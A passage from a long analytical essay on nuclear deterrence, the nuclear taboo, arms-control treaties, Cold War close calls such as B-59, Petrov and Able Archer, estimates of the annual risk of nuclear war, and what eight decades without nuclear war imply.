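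Schelling thought Soviet leaders had absorbed the rule too, even while they denied it. Throughout the 1960s they maintained that any war in Europe was bound to become nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war. The Americans were also building up conventional forces in Europe. Schelling considered both sides' buildup one of the most important arms agreements of the Cold War, although nobody had signed or even acknowledged it.

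He thought the superpowers refrained from attacking each other because they feared retaliation, and from using the bomb on weaker countries because of the taboo. This account fits the record better than either explanation alone.

The tradition of not using nuclear weapons explains the early years less well. Schelling could not remember anyone in 1950 worrying that using the bomb in Korea would spoil such a tradition. The North Korean army had pushed the Americans and South Koreans into a small area around the port of Pusan, and the question of using the bomb might have become urgent if the landing at Inchon had not rescued them. The tradition may have started because that landing succeeded. Schelling said nobody knows whether later leaders would have shown the same restraint if Truman had used the bomb in Korea.

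The same restraint also has explanations that depend less on morality. Nuclear weapons are of little use against guerrillas. A president might also hold back because the victim could have a nuclear-armed ally, or because using the bomb would encourage others to use it later. Goddard and Larkin count all of these as calculations of consequences, which don't require a taboo.

### How firm is the rule?

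Researchers have tried to settle the question by asking the public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) presented Americans with an imaginary military operation in which nuclear weapons were sometimes more effective than conventional ones. They found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Support rose sharply when the nuclear option was better at destroying the target, and opponents mostly feared setting a precedent that could lead to nuclear attacks on America or its allies.

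*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger experiment on 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. Its scenario resembled Truman's choice in 1945. Participants read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. For most of them, the article gave a number of American soldiers who would die if the fighting continued, from 100 up to 40,000. The alternative was a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would end the war sooner and kill either 100,000 or two million civilians.

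Support for the strike rose with the number of soldiers at risk, but a significant number of people preferred to kill two million Iranians even when only 100 American lives were at stake. The researchers then offered people both strikes alongside the ground war, as a president's advisers might. They had predicted that the smaller strike would gain support because it looked mild beside the larger one. They report that people who are appalled by a nuclear strike may come to accept it as a "lesser evil".

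Other surveys show more opposition to using nuclear weapons. In one by UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. Polls quoted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* show that attitudes have changed since the war. In 1945, 22.7% of Americans wished Truman had quickly dropped many more atomic bombs on Japan, and 4.5% opposed using any. By 2015, the figures were 2.9% and 14.4%.

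These results are compatible. People condemn nuclear strikes in general, and some of them change their minds when an interviewer describes a particular strike that would save American soldiers. Support for world government shrank similarly in 1946 when pollsters asked about its details rather than the general idea.

A third kind of experiment suggests why people oppose a nuclear strike. In 2025 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed people arguments for and against a strike side by side, since voters in a real crisis would hear both. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), reports that moral and legal arguments had little effect. The warning that other countries might follow the American example reduced support, even after people had heard the counterarguments.

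This evidence is about voters, so it doesn't show what a president would do. It does suggest that public horror would not reliably restrain leaders, and that much of the taboo is a prudent fear of the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Restraint based on prudence can still last a long time. But Goddard and Larkin point out that restraint based on the number of civilian deaths could weaken as nuclear weapons become smaller and more accurate, while a taboo on anything nuclear would not.

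### The part of international control that governments accepted

Governments rejected the Baruch Plan, but they later adopted a much weaker form of international control. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower had proposed to the United Nations four years earlier. Countries keep their mines and reactors, and the agency's inspectors check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs. This arrangement resembles the inspection scheme that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had considered in 1946 and rejected as unworkable.

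The agency's most important work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they promised to negotiate about disarmament. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspection by the agency, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

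Other agreements dealt with the weapons themselves. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and from 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles. The physicists had regretted that no defence against the bomb was possible, but in 1972 the two governments chose to stay vulnerable by restricting missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

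In 1946 the Soviet Union could not admit inspectors without revealing targets for American bombs. By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos, so each side could count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. This removed one of the main obstacles to an agreement limiting nuclear weapons, but not to one abolishing them, because satellites cannot find hidden bombs.

Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were seven in 1975, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. In 2025 there were nine. Schelling said the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had been more successful than most authorities could claim to have expected.

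Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight each other, and twenty would form 190. Most pairs have no quarrel, so the danger would not have grown fivefold, but each additional arsenal would also have brought its own commanders and its own risk of accidents.

It is less clear how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy's figures reflected how many countries could build a bomb, and many of those may never have wanted one. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The countries that wanted the bomb most either stayed outside the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or announced their withdrawal, as North Korea did in 2003. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites.

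Sweden gave up a serious weapons programme in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined in 1991. Inspections also give a country that would rather not build a bomb some evidence that its neighbour isn't building one. The treaty probably helped a good deal with undecided countries but very little with those determined to build a bomb.

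The treaty was not what kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other, in the war most likely to destroy civilisation. They kept adding to their arsenals for almost two decades after they signed it.

### Two rivals instead of many

In his introduction for the Federation of American Scientists, Ivan Oelrich wrote that *One World or None* anticipated several rival nuclear powers and missed the division into two blocs, which he considered more important than any treaty. He added that deterrence seems to have worked better in the Cold War than the book anticipated, and that the two sides' nuclear forces largely cancelled each other out.

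Peace should be easier to keep between two rivals than among many, because each knows who its enemy is and can concentrate on watching it. Neither needs any ally so badly that the ally can drag it into a war, as Austria-Hungary helped to drag Germany into one in 1914. Waltz, the American political scientist who developed this theory most fully, argued in 1979 that the United States and the Soviet Union would have been far more powerful than any other country even without nuclear weapons, and that both had unusually good reasons to be content with what they held.

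Few people in the 1940s found the prospect of two dominant powers reassuring. Niebuhr thought two powers would be harder to bring under one authority than ten, and Burnham compared them to a grenade with the pin pulled. They may have been right that the two would not unite but wrong that this made war likely.

The number of great powers is hard to credit for the absence of nuclear war, because nobody used a nuclear weapon in the 35 years after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries were nuclear powers. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, the year after both had tested bombs, and used only conventional weapons. Waltz himself, as Jervis notes, later gave more of the credit to nuclear weapons and less to the number of great powers.

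A defender could reply that the division into two blocs mattered most when the weapons were new and the rules unsettled. That is plausible but hard to test, because the two blocs and the fear of retaliation lasted through the same decades. Even if it is true, it is little reassurance now. Oelrich wrote in 2007 that the world was becoming more like the one the book had warned about.

### Was great war dying out anyway?

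In his 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, John Mueller argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have avoided war even without the bomb. If he is right, the physicists' premise that armed states eventually fight was already becoming outdated when they relied on it, and the world needed no substitute for world government.

The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and leaders after 1945 remembered it. The only two countries capable of starting another such war had won the last one and were fairly satisfied with the result. Soviet doctrine favoured subversion and revolution over direct attacks on great powers. Both sides believed that a small conflict could grow into a huge one.

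Mueller thought American factories would have frightened Stalin even if there had been no Hiroshima. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. If the Soviet army had overrun western Europe, it would then have faced years of war against the country that produced all this. Mueller granted that a nuclear war would be worse, but he compared the difference to jumping from the 50th floor instead of the 5th, since anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying would avoid both.

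He placed this in a longer trend. Holland gave up competing as a great power in 1713 and Sweden in 1721, and other warlike countries later did the same. Since 1945, there had been no wars among the 48 richest countries apart from the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia and the short war over the Falklands. His best evidence is the peace between the many pairs of these countries, such as Spain and Italy, where nuclear deterrence can explain very little.

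Jervis, replying in the same issue of the journal, agreed that the great powers had little to gain from war and that Hitler had been exceptionally willing to risk an enormous one. But he thought the difference between conventional and nuclear war mattered a great deal. Most Germans and Japanese survived their defeat and many went on to prosper, while the Soviet Union came out of the war far more powerful. Countries can win even terrible conventional wars, but in an all-out nuclear war both sides would lose everything, perhaps within hours, with no time to negotiate once the losses became unbearable.

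Jervis also doubted that countries without the bomb would have kept expecting a long war. Germany conquered France in six weeks in 1940 and Israel won its 1967 war in six days, and military planners would have kept looking for ways to repeat such successes. Countries satisfied with the status quo can also blunder into war, because one country's defences may look like a threat to its neighbour.

Horror of the First World War did not prevent the Second, which is a difficulty for Mueller's argument. He answered that by the 1930s Hitler was almost the only person in Europe prepared to risk another total war. Even if that is right, one such leader in a powerful country can undo the whole trend away from war. Mueller agreed that the bomb would probably make a great war less likely if such a leader arose. He called this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity", which may be what matters most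 to someone worried about the next several centuries.

Thirty years later, in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller (2018) still held that both Einstein, who expected catastrophe, and Churchill, who expected safety to be "the sturdy child of terror", had exaggerated the bomb's effect on world politics. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. President Putin used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine. They sent weapons and money but did not send their armies to fight. The invasion counts against the idea that developed countries no longer want to go to war. The other countries' restraint fits Jervis's account somewhat better than Mueller's, though Mueller could say that fear of any large war would have been enough to keep their armies out.

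As Mueller pointed out, nobody can rerun the years since 1945 without nuclear weapons. He makes a good case that the physicists overestimated how much the great powers would want to fight, but he does not show that those powers would have been as careful for as long if the worst they had to fear was another war like the Second World War.

### What people built and what happened to them

People who feared nuclear war and did not expect a world government to prevent it built some of these protections on purpose. Others came about for different reasons, and nobody in 1945 could have counted on them.

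| Protection | What it changed in the physicists' argument | Deliberate or unplanned |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Armed states need not fight if both expect to be ruined | The fear came with the second arsenal; planners deliberately built forces that could survive an attack |
| Rule against use | States at war may leave the bomb unused | Began unplanned, against the wishes of Dulles; Kennedy, Johnson and many campaigners later strengthened it |
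| Inspections and treaties | Fewer states can start a nuclear war | Deliberate |
| Two blocs | Fewer great powers, and so fewer ways to stumble into war | Unplanned result of the Second World War |
| Decline of great wars | Armed states may lose interest in fighting one another | Mostly unplanned, though peace societies had worked for it since 1815 |

The deliberate substitutes for world government came late. The inspectorate opened in 1957, the first missile submarine sailed in 1960, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. But the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, which left two hostile states with nuclear weapons. For roughly the next decade, avoiding nuclear war depended mainly on the arsenals being small and vulnerable, on both governments having just been through a world war, and on presidents deciding against using the bomb in Korea before there was much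 of a tradition of not using it.

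## How close did nuclear war come, and how likely is it now?

In the best-documented incidents since 1945 that could have led to nuclear use but did not, several people would still have had to make bad decisions before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. Historians have since learned that one of these incidents was more dangerous than anyone in Washington knew at the time, and that another was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggests. Most central estimates of the annual risk today fall between about one in two thousand and one in a hundred.

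### The submarine B-59

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of a Soviet–American war between a third and a half. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) uses this estimate to question how serious the threat really was. Kennedy did not know that four Soviet submarines on their way to Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo.

One of the submarines, B-59, had to surface on the night of 27 October because its batteries had run down. It came up among the American ships and aircraft that had been hunting it. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was on board. In his only known public account, published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, powerful searchlights, and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. When the captain, Valentin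 Savitsky, climbed up, he could not see or understand what was happening.

In 2012, Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave the fullest account of the next few minutes. He said Savitsky thought the war had started, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

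The evidence for this is thinner than most retellings suggest. Ketov was on a different submarine. Vadim Orlov, whose story a Russian journalist published in 1995, was aboard B-59 but not on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but in 1997 he said only that a captain in that position "could have instinctively" ordered an emergency dive. He did not mention his own role, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting a newspaper headline. He was angry about the journalist's story and wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence about his role proves little either way. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) contrasts a version in which Arkhipov refused to permit a launch with one in which the submarine never came close to launching.

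If Ketov was right, at least three more things had to happen before a nuclear explosion at sea. Savitsky had to get below and pass on his order, the crew had to ready the torpedo, and somebody had to fire it without Arkhipov or anyone else stopping them. A general war would then have required an American nuclear reply and a Soviet answer to that. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out by then, but neither had any control over the first three steps. The submarine commanders kept the incident quiet for almost 40 years.

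### Attacks that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president aboard. Crews of American land-based missiles received preliminary warnings. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers then checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and cancelled the alert.

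The best-known part of this story may be wrong. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning about 250 missiles and then another about 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. But notes written at the time by his military assistant, William Odom, and published in 2020 raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered it, and Brzezinski may have confused two different alarms.

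A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to other command posts to check the lines, and these normally reported 000 missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeroes with twos. On 3 June the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. NORAD then kept its computers running to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings recurred and bomber crews started their engines again.

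American officers dealt with possible attacks through three levels of telephone conference. They held the first between 1,500 and 2,000 times a year, usually about something harmless. The second brought in senior commanders, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the alarm of 3 June reached this level. The third would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened it. For the alarm to end in a launch, officers would have had to disregard satellites and radars that showed nothing, call the third conference and persuade the president. The president would then have had to order an attack, and the crews would have had to carry it out.

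That is a long way from war, but it is still worrying that the officers continued with the procedure that night when they could see that there was no attack. According to a Senate report, every command post was already convinced that the data were false when the duty officer in the Pentagon called the second conference. Putting a person in the chain helps less if the person's checklist doesn't cover a machine that produces nonsensical data.

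The Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, warned Carter that another malfunction might set off another false alert. He called the situation "very serious" in a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published. But he said that the people reading the data would ensure there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was less comfortable. After the 1979 alarm he wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert, raise their own, and start a chain reaction. A defence official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

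### Petrov's alarm

The Soviet system was less secure. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a hunch that the warning was false and stuck to it, according to Physics Today. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were terrible.

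Petrov has become famous as the man who prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and a warning from Oko went automatically through the air defence forces and the General Staff to the political leadership. According to Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, if he had reported the alarm as real, his superiors could have issued a preliminary command that readied the launch system to receive an order. A leader would still have had to give that order. For a launch to follow, Petrov's superiors would have had to believe him, the General Staff would have had to believe them, the leadership would have had to decide to fire before any warhead landed, and the missile crews would have had to obey.

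The General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect an American attack, since frightened men would have challenged him. He has a point, but the generals were responding to an officer who told them the alarm was false. Nobody knows what they would have done if a different officer had told them an attack was under way, with at most 25 minutes before the missiles arrived.

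### Able Archer

Every autumn NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise, from 2 to 11 November, used new message formats and simulated a move through the stages of alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for the British, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real first strike. He connected this fear to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project meant to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Many books and a television series have presented Able Archer as the closest the world came to nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis.

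Miles went through archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries and found almost nothing to support this:

- East German officers summarised NATO's script in advance, down to the five days of simulated nuclear use, and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation.
- RYaN was still a research project. Its staff did not settle on a final list of 292 warning signs until 1986.
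- The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business.
- Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order.
- The Warsaw Pact ended its own alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use and the day a frightened government would have been most worried.

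He also found that most of the later accounts trace back to Gordievsky. The KGB required its stations abroad to report alarming rumours, even ones they did not believe, and Gordievsky may have mistaken one of these reports for Moscow's own opinion.

The year after Miles published, the State Department released a 1989 letter that complicates his account. In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots (1989) recalled serving as the US Air Force's senior intelligence officer in Europe during the exercise. American eavesdroppers later reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had gone on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The War Zone, a military news site, adds that one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment was ordered to load nuclear bombs and be ready within 30 minutes. Perroots had advised against raising the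 American alert in response. If he had known then what he learned later, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given".

Two senior CIA officials who answered Perroots called the episode worrisome and agreed that another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". The State Department removed these records from its published history in 2025, after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original letter. The National Security Archive (2025) posted copies.

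Miles seems right that the Soviet leaders were not about to attack, and Perroots seems right that nuclear-armed aircraft were on alert a few minutes' flight from NATO territory while those leaders paid little attention. For war to start, the United States would have had to raise its own alert, the Soviets would have had to decide that this was real preparation for an attack, and the Politburo would have had to approve a strike and have the crews ordered to carry it out. An American counter-alert was quite possible, and Perroots avoided it without knowing how much depended on his advice.

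### Luck or safeguards?

A 2014 Chatham House study of such incidents concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". It gave much of the credit to individuals who made good decisions, often against protocol or political guidance. Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar who helped write the study, has since argued that people are overconfident about nuclear crises because they credit good control for outcomes that depended on things nobody controlled. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thinks serious accidents are normal in systems this complicated, and that officials who blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape learn very little from them. He points out that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or had been in a crisis with the United States.

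By contrast, Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to war. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and his co-author credit a combination of prudent leaders, professional soldiers, good luck and divine providence for the avoidance of nuclear war.

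The two sides disagree partly because they have different incidents in mind. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for Tertrais. The Americans had built two independent kinds of sensor so that a fault in one part of the system would not convince anyone of an attack, and this worked every time. Pelopidas has good evidence in the B-59 incident, since the Soviet navy had not put Arkhipov on that submarine to restrain its captain, and nobody had planned for a man with signalling equipment to be standing on the stairs.

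The rest of the dispute is about how the remaining steps are related. Suppose five things have to go wrong before a launch, and on an ordinary day each has a 10% chance of going wrong once the one before it has. All five then go wrong in one incident out of 100,000. In a severe crisis, when everybody expects an attack, the chance at each step might be 50%, and then all five go wrong in one incident out of 32. Having many steps is therefore reassuring only if they fail independently, and fear can weaken all of them at once. We can learn very little from a peacetime false alarm about what the same alarm would do on a day like 27 October 1962.

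The record of close calls may understate the danger in some ways and overstate it in others. Governments and navies hide embarrassing incidents, so there are probably some that outsiders have never heard of. But people tend to exaggerate the known incidents when they retell them, as they did with Able Archer. Adding up the famous ones as if each had an even chance of destroying civilisation would overstate the risk.

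### What the estimates measure

Baum and colleagues searched for attempts to calculate the probability of nuclear war and found only a handful from seven decades. They built a model of 14 ways a nuclear war could start and collected 60 relevant historical incidents. They declined to calculate a probability themselves because historians disagree too much about how close the incidents came to war, though others have given estimates.

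In 2008, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of full-scale nuclear war by one route, a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. Only one of them did, which gives 2% a year. He guessed that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplied together, these give an annual risk of 0.02% to 0.5%. The 6% and 2% figures are based on a few past events, but the 25-fold range in the result comes entirely from the two guesses.

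In a later paper, Hellman used a simpler method, estimating the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war from any cause only to the nearest power of ten. He thought 10% a year was almost surely too high and 0.1% too low, and settled on about 1%.

In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the risk that the United States or Russia would attack because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In their model false alarms arrive at random, at rates taken partly from American records of warning conferences. Each alarm has some chance of getting past the officers who check it, and if it does, there is some chance that a leader will launch in response, which can be higher during a crisis. Their central estimate was about 1% a year, with a range from well under 0.1% to about 7%. They had decent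 data on how often alarms occur but none on how likely a president is to launch after believing one, since no president has been in that position.

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, published a survey of more than 100 nuclear experts and about 40 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The survey defined a nuclear catastrophe as an event in which nuclear weapons kill at least ten million people. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

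The table converts these estimates to a common scale, assuming that the risk stays the same each year.

| Estimate | What it counts | Annual risk | Over about 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war growing out of a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.4% to 10% |
| Hellman, later | Full-scale nuclear war by any route | About 1% | 18% |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013 | American–Russian nuclear war started by a false alarm | About 1%, with a range from under 0.1% to 7% | 18%, and up to 77% |
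| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | At least ten million deaths from nuclear weapons | About 0.24% | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | About 0.05% | 1% |

The central figures differ by a factor of twenty. Different definitions explain some of this, since a war could involve a few nuclear weapons and kill far fewer than ten million people. But a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would almost certainly kill more than ten million, so definitions cannot explain the whole gap. False alarms are only one of the ways such a war could start. If they alone add 1% a year, the total cannot be 0.24%, let alone 0.05%. Either the fault tree's probability that a false alarm would fool a president is too high, or the forecasters' estimates are too low.

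There are reasons to doubt both. The model's builders had to guess at the steps that matter most, and anyone who shares Tertrais's opinion of the people in charge would choose lower numbers. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right, so their record is weaker evidence of how well they can forecast an event that has never happened. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war are more likely to make a career of studying it.

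Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, assumes about a 0.35% chance per year of a large-scale nuclear war. A few tenths of a percent is a reasonable working figure for a war that kills tens of millions, but nobody has the evidence to show that it is more accurate than 1% or 0.05%.

### The danger in 2026

All of these estimates predate the events of 2026, and several agreements that reduced the danger have weakened since the estimates were made. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, but President Trump said he wanted a new treaty instead. The expiry lets both countries put stored warheads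 back on their missiles and makes each side's plans harder for the other to predict. It does not in itself make a surprise attack more attractive, because both countries still have submarines that would survive one.

China, which New START never covered, had about 600 warheads by 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2019. When the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met for their 2026 review, they had not agreed on a final document since 2010. But the world had about 12,000 nuclear warheads in 2025, down from about 70,000 in 1986, so a war today might do less damage than one in the 1980s even if it is no less likely.

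In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The setting is the judgement of a committee that wants to get the public's attention, and it now covers climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence as well as nuclear war. It does not measure the risk of nuclear war, though people often quote it as if it did. In the clock's early decades, the setting was decided by the *Bulletin*'s editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report. He put the clock at seven minutes in 1960 and left it there throughout the Cuban crisis, which was over within two weeks.

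Wars involving nuclear-armed states are better evidence. In October 2022, when Russian troops were retreating in Ukraine, President Biden said the world had not faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban crisis. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon then, or in June 2025 after Ukrainian drones destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers. Many strategists would once have expected such an attack to bring a nuclear reply.

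The month before, India and Pakistan had fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Each fired missiles and drones at the other's air bases before they agreed to a ceasefire. Optimists can point out that two nuclear powers fought and stopped within a week. But a missile can cross that border in a few minutes, so an officer deciding whether one carries a nuclear warhead has far less time than Petrov had.

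## Do eight decades without nuclear war prove the claim false?

Eight decades without nuclear war disprove every version of the claim that set a deadline. Russell expected one of three things to have happened by the end of the twentieth century, and none of them did. The record does not disprove the weaker version, that nuclear war will come eventually unless a world government prevents it. The 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb make a high annual risk of nuclear war implausible, but they are quite consistent with a risk that would make war likely within a few centuries.

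### The forecasts with a date

Burnham thought in 1947 that any remedy had to work within ten years. In 1960 C. P. Snow gave the nuclear powers another ten years unless they cut their arsenals drastically, but they enlarged them over that decade. Russell allowed fifty years. All three deadlines passed without nuclear war or world government.

Russell's forecast deserves the most attention because he said one of his three outcomes would occur unless something "unforeseeable" happened. In 2021 Stefan Schubert, a researcher at Oxford, posted the passage online and called it "quite wrong". UnHerd then listed ten possibilities for what the unforeseeable thing was, some of them jokes. The list included divine providence, the profits of trade, fear of mutual destruction, the end of Soviet communism, and Stanislav Petrov.

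Most of the serious candidates do not help Russell. Viner, Brodie and Orwell had all written about mutual fear before 1950. Hardly anyone then foresaw the collapse of the Soviet Union, but it came in 1991, when 41 of the 50 years Russell's prediction covered had passed without a nuclear war. Petrov's lucky guess was unforeseeable in its details, but anyone could have foreseen that an officer might one day make one.

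Russell's third outcome, a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons, has not happened. In 2025 nine governments had nuclear weapons. A defender of the claim might say that the United Nations, the European Union and heavy trade between rivals amount to a little of that outcome, but none of them gives one government control of the major weapons.

The record also counts against the narrower claim that survival required international control. No international body has ever taken charge of the American or Soviet warheads, as the plans of 1946 intended. Inspections may well have made the world safer by limiting the number of nuclear states, but humanity survived these decades without the international control that Oppenheimer and Baruch had asked for.

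### What 77 peaceful years can rule out

If the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − *p*) to the power of 77. The count starts in August 1949 because only one country had the bomb before then.

Hellman pictures the years of deterrence as tosses of a coin that has always landed tails so far. Nobody knows how heavily the coin is weighted, but some weightings explain the run of tails much better than others:

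| Annual risk | Chance of no war in 77 years | Belief in this risk after the record, if it started level with 0.5% | Chance of war in the next 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 58% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 68% | – | 63% |
| 1% | 46% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.03% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The third column uses Bayes's rule, a formula for how far evidence should move someone's beliefs. Suppose someone in 1949 thought annual risks of 5% and 0.5% were equally likely. The chance of the peace lasting this long was 68% if the risk was 0.5% and 2% if it was 5%, so the record favours the lower figure by about 35 to 1. That person should now give the 5% figure a probability of about 3%.

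The same person would learn very little about a 1% risk. Under that risk, the peace had a 46% chance, not much lower than 68%, so the person's belief in the 1% risk would fall only from 50% to about 40%. The peace would have to last about 580 years in all before that belief dropped to 5%.

These results depend on how confident a person was at the start. Someone who was 99% sure of the 5% figure in 1949 would still be about 74% sure of it today. So a convinced pessimist could follow the rule correctly and remain a pessimist.

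Russell never estimated the annual risk of a great nuclear war, but his deadline implies a figure. Anyone 95% sure that fifty years without a world government would bring such a war must put the annual risk at about 6% or higher. At that rate, the chance of going 77 years without such a war was less than 1%. Hellman makes a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He rules out an annual risk of 10% because deterrence had already lasted about 60 years without anyone using a nuclear weapon in war.

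Hellman is much harder on people who treat the record as proof of safety. In *How Confident Should a Nuclear Optimist Be*, he compares them with the managers of the American space shuttle before Challenger broke up in 1986. He argues that even 23 perfect launches would not have justified confidence in the 24th, and the launches had not been perfect, because hot gas had burned partway through some of the rubber seals. A rocket that fails on average once in 25 launches has a 39% chance of 23 successes in a row.

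Others have used Bayes's rule and reached much more pessimistic estimates. *What Are the Odds* (2018) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over the period it studies at more than 50%. An even chance over 77 years is about 0.9% a year, and the table shows why the record alone cannot refute that rate.

The risk has not been the same every year. If 1962 alone carried a 30% chance of nuclear war and every other year carried 0.5%, the chance of coming through all 77 would have been about 48%. The record puts a limit on the total risk over the whole period but gives very little evidence of how that risk was spread. The arithmetic is therefore consistent with the belief that the Cuban crisis was terrifying and most other years were fairly safe.

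### Has war itself become rarer?

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 provides little data. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, studied large wars of every kind to see whether the decades since 1945 have been peaceful enough to show that something changed.

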